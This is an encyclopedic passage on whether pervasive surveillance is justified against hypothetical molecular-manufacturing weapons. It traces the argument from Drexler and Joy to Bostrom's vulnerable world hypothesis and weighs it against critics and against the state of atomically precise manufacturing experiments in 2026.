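# Pervasive surveillance as a safeguard against nanotechnology weapons

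## Nanotechnology weapons and the first proposals to watch for them

Pervasive surveillance is one of several safeguards that writers on nanotechnology have proposed against weapons that nobody can yet build. The weapons would come from molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. If such machines became cheap and common, a small group might make devastating weapons from common materials in an ordinary room, and police or inspectors outside would have little to notice. Preventing that could mean watching what almost everyone does. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the danger in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to any technology that makes mass destruction easy.

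### The design on paper

Much of what shops sell as nanotechnology is unrelated to nanotechnology weapons. The sunscreens, motor oils and car polishes that carry the label contain very fine particles, and Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* classes them as "small-particle chemistry".

In molecular manufacturing, a machine of the kind Drexler proposed would hold a single reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, turn it the right way round and let the bond form only there. A chemist, by contrast, mixes substances and lets their molecules collide until enough of them react. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, compares Drexler's device to an enzyme or a ribosome (the part of a living cell that builds proteins). He thinks the popular picture of a microscopic robot snapping atoms together with its fingers has distorted the idea.

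A nanofactory is a hypothetical small appliance that would make finished products this way, including copies of itself. In an interview for *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Drexler described it as a programmable machine, desktop-sized or larger, that would work from a data file, as a 3D printer does, and take in simple molecules of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. In the version in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), many tiny assemblers would each spend a few hours building one block, large enough to hold a motor or a computer, and simple robotics would then fasten the blocks into larger and larger pieces. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) estimated that a ten-kilogram factory would make ten kilograms of products in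 hours or less, and that raw materials would be the main cost. With feedstock at a dollar a kilogram, a laptop with a billion processors would cost about a dime.

A replicator is a machine that can make copies of itself from materials around it. In his first book, Drexler pictured molecular manufacturing as the work of microscopic self-copying assemblers, which gave rise to the popular fear of "nanobots". He later concluded that this approach was needlessly complex and that a desktop factory could do the job without microscopic self-copying machines. A nanofactory that can build a second nanofactory is very different from a replicator in the wild, because somebody has to supply it with feedstock and power.

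### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built a nanofactory, or any part of one that makes useful products. Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that the technology "does not currently exist, and may not be feasible". A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's engineering analysis in 2006. According to Drexler, the committee found that error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and asked for experiments.

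Some of those experiments have now happened. The nearest to Drexler's scheme comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose team includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the field's long-standing theorists. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team placed carbon on silicon two atoms at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero. Their tools are single molecules standing upright on a surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. A flat, hydrogen-coated silicon chip hangs above them. The operators first knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip with voltage pulses, which leaves a reactive spot, and then strip the cap from a tool. They bring chip and tool together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair.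 The carbon bonds to the silicon and breaks away from the tool when the operators pull back. They use a fresh tool for the next pair.

The team's largest reported pattern is an X of eighteen carbon atoms. In another series, they built two four-carbon chains side by side in four transfers, which worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. Together, those rates give about a 70 percent chance of all four succeeding on the first attempt. The Ottawa apparatus makes one transfer at a time, whereas a nanofactory would have to run enormous numbers of them in parallel and fail far less often. A ten-kilogram lump of carbon contains roughly 5 × 10²⁶ atoms. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, calls the result a step closer to molecular assemblers but not yet the leap.

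Other lines of work are at a comparable stage. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build custom materials (AZoNano, *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom*, 2026). It needed more than 25 hours to make one structure, according to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026). DNA origami, in which researchers fold DNA strands into designed shapes, is closer to practical use, but *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) lists stability, scale and manufacturing among the remaining barriers.

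The people who warned most urgently about nanoweapons expected much faster progress. Mike Treder co-founded and ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a nonprofit that studied the policy problems. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) thought that general-purpose molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015 and "almost certainly" would by 2020. Because that forecast failed, the weapons described below are best treated as deductions from a design, with no observed case behind them, though the failure does not show that the machines are impossible.

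### Why theorists expected the weapons to be cheap and hard to trace

A nanoweapon is a weapon of any size that molecular manufacturing produces or makes possible. In a 1997 paper, Mark Gubrud considered it obvious that the technology could yield much better conventional arms, such as lighter guns that carry more ammunition. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, has the paper in its archive.

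The weapons were expected to be cheap because the factory could copy itself. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, assumed portable appliances that produce their own weight in goods every day. If one such factory and all its copies each made another copy daily, there would be about a million after twenty days, provided that feedstock and power held out. An attacker could then make as many weapons as they liked. Treder (2007), in *Systems of Mass Disruption*, doubted that an attacker would need an exotic warhead, because millions of devices no more sophisticated than a petrol bomb would cause mass destruction if they all reached precise targets at once. The weapons could also be small. The 2003 article from the Federation of American Scientists described a hypothetical surgical robot, thinner than a hypodermic needle, with a full set of sensors, and a weapon could use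 the same parts.

The argument that nanotechnology weapons would be hard to trace goes back to a contrast Drexler drew with nuclear bombs in 1986. Devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would require rare isotopes and great quantities of special hardware, but a replicator able to do as much harm could start as a speck of ordinary elements. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the contrast famous in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He observed that governments could monitor nuclear work partly because atomic tests are conspicuous and radioactivity is easy to measure. The newer technologies would need only knowledge, without large facilities or rare raw materials. Treder added that once a design was ready, a nanofactory could produce it in vast numbers overnight, so an inspection that found no stockpile would give little assurance that there wouldn't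 be one a week later.

One step in this argument is weaker than it looks, because a system built from ordinary elements may still need them in a specially prepared form. Ventura expects any realistic system to need prepared feedstocks, reaction tools, error management and a library of tested processes, and Drexler also wrote that sensibly designed assemblers would require specially prepared materials. If they are right, inspectors might be able to track suppliers of feedstock. But a feedstock of simple carbon compounds would be far harder to trace than enriched uranium.

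### Accidents, states and small groups

Popular discussion of the danger has mostly concerned an accident called "gray goo", in which escaped replicators multiply until they consume the biosphere. Joy thought that a simple laboratory mishap could cause this, but specialists came to disagree. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Freitas and Merkle, concludes that molecular manufacturing carries no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point. Such a machine would need five separate capabilities at once, and somebody would have to combine them on purpose. The laws of physics do not appear to forbid that, so the worry shifts from careless engineers to malicious ones. Surveillance is proposed as a way to detect malicious work, which good laboratory design cannot prevent.

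A government could also use nanotechnology maliciously. Treder feared an arms race in which no country could estimate its neighbour's strength and each had a reason to strike first. In a later essay, *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, he wrote that a war between two sides with the technology could kill billions, while a war in which only one side had it might end quickly and leave the victor in command of the world. Surveillance of private citizens would do little to prevent either kind of war, since governments would be the ones conducting it.

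The case for universal monitoring comes from the threat of small groups. The starkest version is in the 2003 article, which says that once weapons or the factories that make them have dispersed, stopping guerrilla use would take "inspection of literally every cubic millimeter, or continuous surveillance of entire populations". The article doesn't estimate how many people would want to carry out such an attack or how many would have the skill.

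### From automated shields to watching people

In 1986, Drexler proposed safeguards aimed more at machines than at people. One was a restricted nanofactory, which he called a limited assembler system, that would make only approved products and could not copy itself. Another was an active shield, an automated defence that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere by finding and destroying dangerous replicators. He also warned that states could use the technology against their own citizens.

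*Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, develops the restricted factory into a scheme of regulation. Researchers would test new devices inside sealed laboratories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, behind walls a centimetre thick. To a machine of that size, the wall would be like kilometres of rock, and only information would get out. Once a device had passed inspection, ordinary factories could make it cheaply for everyone, so few people would have a reason to break the rules. The three writers assumed that someone would eventually escape the controls, and they wanted regulation to allow time for building defences. They discussed surveillance briefly and uneasily, writing that it could reduce some risks but that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched".

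The novelist and physicist David Brin took up that problem in *The Transparent Society* (1998). His starting point was cheap cameras rather than nanotechnology, and he argued for a society in which citizens and the powerful can watch each other.

Joy rejected shields. He argued that a shield strong enough to stop replicators would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He proposed relinquishment, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later extended to other countries. Relinquishment would still require surveillance. Because the same research has commercial and military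 uses, Joy thought inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the danger was real but disputed Joy's remedy. He argued that a government could not shut down nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it grows out of miniaturisation in every branch of industry. A broad ban, he warned, would drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise to themselves. He preferred narrow prohibitions. Engineers would agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment, and any self-copying device would have to get its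 instructions from a secure central server, which Merkle called the broadcast architecture. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up was that computer viruses, by his estimate, did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that these viruses rarely kill anyone, but replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. The comparison is still weaker than he suggested, because defenders against computer viruses have learned from thousands of failures, and a defence against replicators might not survive its first failure. His objection to a broad ban does not depend on the analogy, but it also applies to the narrower rules he proposed, since someone building in secret could ignore those too.

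The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology shared Kurzweil's view that relinquishment was impractical, and added that it would deny the poor immense benefits. The 2003 article, which drew on the Center's work, leaned toward a single international programme that would distribute nanofactories widely with tight built-in technical limits. It acknowledged that people shut out by the limits would have strong reasons to steal or crack the machines, and that a black market in small, self-contained factories would be hard to stop. In March 2006 the Center published eleven essays by a task force formed the year before. Its announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), lists essays by Kurzweil on dangers and defences, Freitas on whether the technology was too dangerous to allow, Tom Cowper on policing, and Brin. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* followed in 2019, with an argument that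 no longer depended on nanotechnology.

### The same factory makes the cameras

A nanofactory could make sensors as easily as weapons. *Unbounding the Future* had already noted that low-cost manufacturing makes surveillance equipment less expensive. In 2005, Treder estimated that enough networked computers to supply everyone in the world would cost less than a million dollars, and that another million would buy networked cameras "so governments can watch our every move". The 2003 article predicted that criminals and neighbours would also have small, cheap spying devices.

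So the threat and the safeguard would arrive together, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to have the safeguard first. An attacker needs only one working design and a few days, while a surveillance system needs installation, operators, legal authority and some degree of public consent, none of which a nanofactory can supply. To be ready, a government would have to start earlier with ordinary electronics, and its citizens would lose privacy while the weapons were still hypothetical. Phones and cheap networked cameras have already spread across much of the world without molecular manufacturing, while the largest carbon pattern from the Ottawa laboratory has eighteen atoms.

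## Deciding whether the threat requires watching everyone

Because nanoweapons do not exist, the case for watching everyone rests on an argument about what would follow if they did. Bostrom gives the fullest version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black one more because of luck than wise policy.

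### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

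Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without giving a reason, and giving the reason would have spread the secret. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt and the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students and professors would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would have found the method independently. The government could have tried to remove the ingredients instead, but a civilisation can't give up metal, people would have hidden batteries, and broken glass would have remained for years. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have been destroying cities. Bostrom expects that the authorities would end up paying informants, raiding homes and monitoring people continuously, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight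 civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build them.

The physics in the story is wrong, but nobody knew that beforehand. The need for fissile material keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands, but energy costs alone would not. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion is worth about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, and that one American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne.

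### The hypothesis stated exactly

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
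- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted a harm just large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to a drastic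 remedy. Ordinary terrorism falls far short of it, and he describes even the September 11 attacks as insignificantly small by this standard.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how they would lead to devastation. Surveillance of citizens is useful against some types and close to useless against others.

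| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | Value of watching citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few individuals or small groups use a technology that is very destructive and easy to use | Easy nukes | Central |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Doubtful, and possibly harmful |
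| Type-2b | A great many people each do slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than forecast | Seldom needed, since the state can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Type-0 | Responsible people go ahead with a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | Little, since nobody is planning an attack |

Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotonnes. That might not create the vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. A bomb that destroys one city could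 also devastate the world if it were so easy to make that hundreds of people each used one independently.

### Why he finds other measures insufficient

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by a process of elimination. A vulnerable world could in principle protect itself by restricting technology, by changing people's motives, by policing or by global governance, but he argues that the first two would give only partial protection.

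Halting all technological development would require nearly all invention to stop everywhere. Nick Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and also a catastrophe in its own right, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He is more sympathetic to dropping particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would also make bomb material easier to produce. He would like protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time, but it does not solve the problem if the defence is much harder to invent than the weapon.

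The sociologist James Hughes had reached a similar view about nanotechnology in particular in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He rejected Joy's proposal to relinquish the technology because governments have never managed to completely prohibit a technology that also had valuable peaceful uses. A ban would also stop the countries that obeyed it from researching defences while others cheated, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 convention.

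Some weapons would need only one willing user anywhere in the world, so changing everyone else's motives would achieve nothing. Others would need hundreds or thousands of users. Bostrom does not know how many a future weapon would need, so he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely, and he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members and the number of attackers needed is between 1 and 8,000. Cutting the residual to 4,000 helps only if more than 4,000 attackers are needed, which has a probability of about 8 percent (log 2 ÷ log 8,000) under Bostrom's assumption. Screening people works better in the early years of a technology, when perhaps only the staff of one kind of laboratory can use it.

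Bostrom then considers narrower measures. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover an idea, and openly trying to censor it may draw attention to it, as he suspects happened with avian flu research. Controlling materials works well when the ingredients are rare but fails when they are already widespread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that advanced atomically precise manufacturing could in principle run on low-cost feedstock. Deterrence does not stop people who accept the consequences of being caught. More careful risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads to some further measure, and a laboratory that is cautious cannot make others follow its example.

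That leaves two capacities. States would need preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with his High-tech Panopticon, in which people wear cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. The world would also need governance strong enough to make states cooperate when doing so goes against their security interests.

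The weak point in this elimination is that each measure fails against a different imagined weapon. Controlling materials would not stop bombs made of glass and batteries, and reforming people's motives would not stop a weapon that needs only one user. Bostrom can argue this way because he wants a general capacity to protect against whatever dangerous technology is invented. A government worried about nanofactories has a narrower problem, and a measure that fails against another weapon might still work against them.

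### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter. That would be more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. He bases the rate on his judgement about human variety, not on a survey or count. He reasons that in any large population, somebody will be motivated by ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

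How much the figure matters depends on the weapon. If each attack killed a million people, reaching the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 successful attacks, so about 15 percent of the 8,000 potential attackers would have to succeed. If the true rate were one in ten million, there would be only 800 potential attackers, and the death toll would stay below the threshold even if they all succeeded. But if a single use of the weapon could cross the threshold, even a rate of one in a billion would mean about eight people in the world were willing to use it. If such people occur at random, the chance of there being none is about 1 in 3,000.

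If one person in a hundred had an unrestricted nanofactory, and owning one had nothing to do with motive, only 80 of the 8,000 willing people would have the means to attack. Eighty attackers who could each destroy a city would cause unprecedented harm, but probably not devastation in Bostrom's sense. If their weapons could copy themselves and spread, far fewer than 80 would be enough. The case for watching everyone is therefore much stronger for replicators than for guns, drones or bombs made in nanofactories, though the early literature discussed them together.

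### Where nanoweapons belong

A nanoweapon that one person could make at home, and that did enough harm, would create a Type-1 vulnerability. The 2003 article from the Federation of American Scientists warned of this danger.

Bostrom himself, however, mentions atomically precise manufacturing in a passage about states. He lists it with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence as a possible source of a new "safe first strike". His model is the Cold War, when by the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side fired first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear alone could have started a war. The nanotechnology arms race that Treder feared has the same structure.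 Bostrom adds that an automated manufacturing technology might also make physical resources more valuable, which could make conquest profitable again.

Watching citizens does little about any of this, since the people planning the attack would be running the cameras, and it could make things worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance would add to that control. It might also make arms treaties easier to verify, but unless states have a reliable way to settle disputes, he thinks it equally plausible that surveillance would, on balance, increase the danger of war.

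The same technology could create both vulnerabilities, one after the other. Governments or large companies would probably own the first nanofactories, so an arms race could begin before private citizens had access to them. The Type-1 danger would start later, when private citizens could get unrestricted factories or the designs for them. Domestic surveillance would target this later danger, but during the arms race it would strengthen the governments most likely to be dangerous.

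### One refusing state

Even for Type-1 weapons, surveillance within one country is not enough. Bostrom's example is a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. If every state but one monitored its population effectively, someone in the remaining state could still make the weapon, and the disease would spread across borders. Attackers from monitored countries would also have good reason to move there. Bostrom concludes that it would be unacceptable for even a single state to go without continuous surveillance or some other safeguard that works almost perfectly. He compares a state that refuses to provide either to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the state is well governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy.

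This is why he says such cases need global governance as well as policing. Somebody has to be able to compel the last holdout. For the hypothesis's purposes, he writes, it would in theory suffice if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

One country's refusal to monitor its people would matter less if the weapon did not spread. At one in a million, a refusing country of eight million people would contain about eight members of the apocalyptic residual, plus any who moved there. If each destroyed a city, the deaths would fall far short of 1.2 billion. This reasoning is weaker for nanofactories, because a factory that can copy itself could let one unmonitored workshop export weapons.

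The history of arms inspection gives little reason to expect every state to take part. Hughes notes that Iran and North Korea resisted nuclear inspectors, but also that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of its own nuclear facilities in the arms-reduction treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force with no means of investigation. Negotiators tried to add spot inspections, but the Bush administration pulled out of the talks in 2001, citing commercial secrets and the secrecy of American biodefence research. Hughes still wanted an international body that could verify compliance, backed by serious sanctions.

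These refusals also show that foreign inspection of state laboratories would be the hardest part of the scheme to get. Many governments would be glad to monitor their own citizens, but they have been much less willing to let foreigners check their laboratories, where nanoweapons would be likely to appear first.

### How many people would want to do it

Bostrom's best-known examples of willing attackers are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but it isn't clear that either wanted to end civilisation. Groups with that aim seem to be rare. The Irregular Warfare Initiative describes one, RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally conscious revolutionaries.

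In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman found that several violent groups had shown an interest in threatening human survival, but that the ambition had "vastly outweighed their capability". Kallenborn said in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that most terrorists are probably not interested in annihilation, because they have constituencies and goals.

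Past incompetence offers little reassurance, since a Type-1 technology by definition makes competence unnecessary. The rarity of the motive is more relevant, because it suggests that Bostrom's figure of one in a million may be too high for people who want everyone dead. But the record of organised groups is weak evidence about solitary people, who leave fewer traces until they act.

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that the label "apocalyptic residual" covers two kinds of groups that are worth distinguishing. Some would cause great destruction as a means to a goal, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them or meet part of their demands. Others want destruction for its own sake, and only prevention will stop them. Brewer expects the second kind to be far less common and, other things being equal, less competent and less well connected.

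Surveillance might also change the size of the residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the residual is not a fixed group of people, and that totalitarian rule is one of the things that enlarge it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance moves gradually towards totalitarianism, radicalises more people and so increases the danger it was meant to reduce. He would put effort into deradicalisation and into limiting totalitarian movements.

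The mechanism is believable, but a novel is weak evidence of how large the effect would be. By Bostrom's logarithmic arithmetic, if halving the residual lowers the risk by 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much, so a surveillance system that stopped most attacks would still reduce the risk overall. Ćirković's objection would be serious if surveillance multiplied the residual many times, or if it made enemies of the people who operate the system.

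### Whether small groups are becoming deadlier

If technology were steadily increasing individuals' power to cause destruction, some evidence of it might already be visible. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with any of guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking, although many people in the technology industry believed they could.

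Hanson quoted two others who shared his doubt. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

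This is good evidence against a gradual slide into vulnerability, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would arrive as a jump. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives drawn up in 1932. Nielsen recalls that William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, people who expect a jump ought to be able to say where it will come from. For nanoweapons, the proposed source is Drexler's design, and the largest experiments so far remain many orders of magnitude away from it.

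### Whether defence keeps pace

In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. How dangerous a technology is depends on what else a society has. Nielsen's example is fire, which became much easier to live with once societies had fire-retardant materials, firefighting equipment and suitable laws.

Recent writing on AI policy is mostly pessimistic about defence against other weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have large advantages in biology, because an engineered germ can multiply faster than anyone can develop a cure, and in critical infrastructure, where an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. It cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which failed to produce an impermeable shield despite heavy investment. The *International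 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more guarded. It cites one study which suggests that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and it treats how to shift the balance as an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that building defences could succeed, since they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

The strongest point for Bostrom is that defence has to succeed everywhere, while offence needs only one success. But this concerns protection in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that even for computer attacks it is probably not feasible to define a single overall balance, because the phrase can refer to the damage done, the difficulty of attacking or the temptation to attack. Anyone judging the balance for nanoweapons would have to specify the weapon and the defence. Drexler and Joy disagreed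 about automated shields, but neither had a device to test.

### Whether narrower controls would do

Bostrom writes that, in practice, it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions in the fields where black balls seem most likely, rather than with universal surveillance. In biotechnology, these include background checks on laboratory staff, better tracking of key equipment, and rules that make suppliers verify their customers. Machines that make DNA could be limited to a few closely monitored companies that produce it to order, instead of being sold to anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at small cost.

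He also mentions intermediate forms of policing. The state could deny the necessary equipment to people it only weakly suspects, or require only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear monitors. Both approaches depend on some idea of who is dangerous, and a solitary attacker with no record would not be on the list.

Drexler's restricted nanofactory is the nanotechnology equivalent of the monitored DNA company. If such machines were in general use, the authorities could watch the factories and the supply of any specially prepared feedstock instead of people. Universal surveillance would be necessary only if somebody could crack a factory or build one from scratch, feed it untracked materials, and make something that existing defences could not stop. The 2003 article's warning about stolen and cracked machines is a serious reason to doubt the factories' locks, but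 how well they would hold depends on the design of particular machines, which nobody can assess until there are machines to examine.

Ćirković objects to the urn for a related reason. He argues that drawing balls at random is a poor model of technology because inventions grow out of earlier inventions. He proposes mapping the "tech tree" to find the dangerous branches in advance. He compares Bostrom to a driver who doesn't know which part of his car has failed and concludes that he must replace all of them, whereas a good mechanic has a map of the car in mind. Nanotechnology is one of the better cases for this approach, since Drexler and others spent decades working out what molecular machines might do before anyone could build them. They have not been able to establish when such machines will arrive, though, and Treder's forecast of 2020 shows how wrong the dates can be. Ćirković also accepts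 that a critic could call the whole task too complex. Where a map does exist, it weakens Bostrom's reason for wanting a general capacity against surprises, because a government that can see a dangerous branch coming can prepare for it.

### Whether anyone can test the hypothesis

Nielsen points out that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. If no disaster happens, a believer can reply that the black ball is still in the urn, or that governance has improved enough to prevent disaster. If somebody invented a cheap device that wiped out humanity, this would show that at least one black ball existed, but not that the disaster had been close to inevitable.

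He suggests comparing it with a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. He thinks most people who work in science and technology take the friendly view for granted, and he held it himself for most of his life. He now takes the other view seriously because fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons were all hard to predict before people encountered or understood them. Such evidence can make either view more or less plausible without settling which is right.

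A claim that nobody can refute is a poor basis for a permanent institution. Hanson makes a similar complaint, citing the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios can support more governance and others can support less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He adds that the policy world responded badly to extreme nanotechnology scenarios in the past, and he thinks this history should be studied. The objection applies only partly to the narrower claim about nanoweapons, because that claim leads to testable predictions. Experiments can show whether molecular machines work, what feedstock they need, and whether anyone can lock them securely.

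### A reason in favour, and an overall verdict

Bostrom writes that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of vulnerabilities, and that this is "a considerable reason in favor" of them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. Readers have often taken him to be recommending mass surveillance. A commenter on the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* corrected this reading, noting that Bostrom calls surveillance necessary only on the assumption that a certain kind of weapon exists.

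Bostrom drew the distinction himself in April 2019, after presenting the idea to a TED audience in Vancouver (Bostrom, 2019, *How civilization could destroy itself*). Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, covered the talk in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, which quotes his reply that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, and he conceded that surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

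The case for pervasive surveillance against nanoweapons weakens with each condition it depends on. If someone estimated a 10 percent chance that nanoweapons could be made at home, and a 20 percent chance that factory locks, supply controls and defences would all fail against them, the chance of both would be 2 percent. With more than a billion lives at risk, that would justify considerable expense and inconvenience, but not a surveillance system with a similar chance of causing a comparable disaster.

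The reason also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. It does not support monitoring for ordinary crime or dissent, although the same equipment could be used for that too. Bostrom wrote that he would say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, because people already knew them well. Hanson disagreed with him most on this point. He argued that if new technology can bring governance benefits that nobody has yet appreciated, it can also bring unappreciated governance dangers, which deserve an equally careful search.

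## Choosing who watches whom

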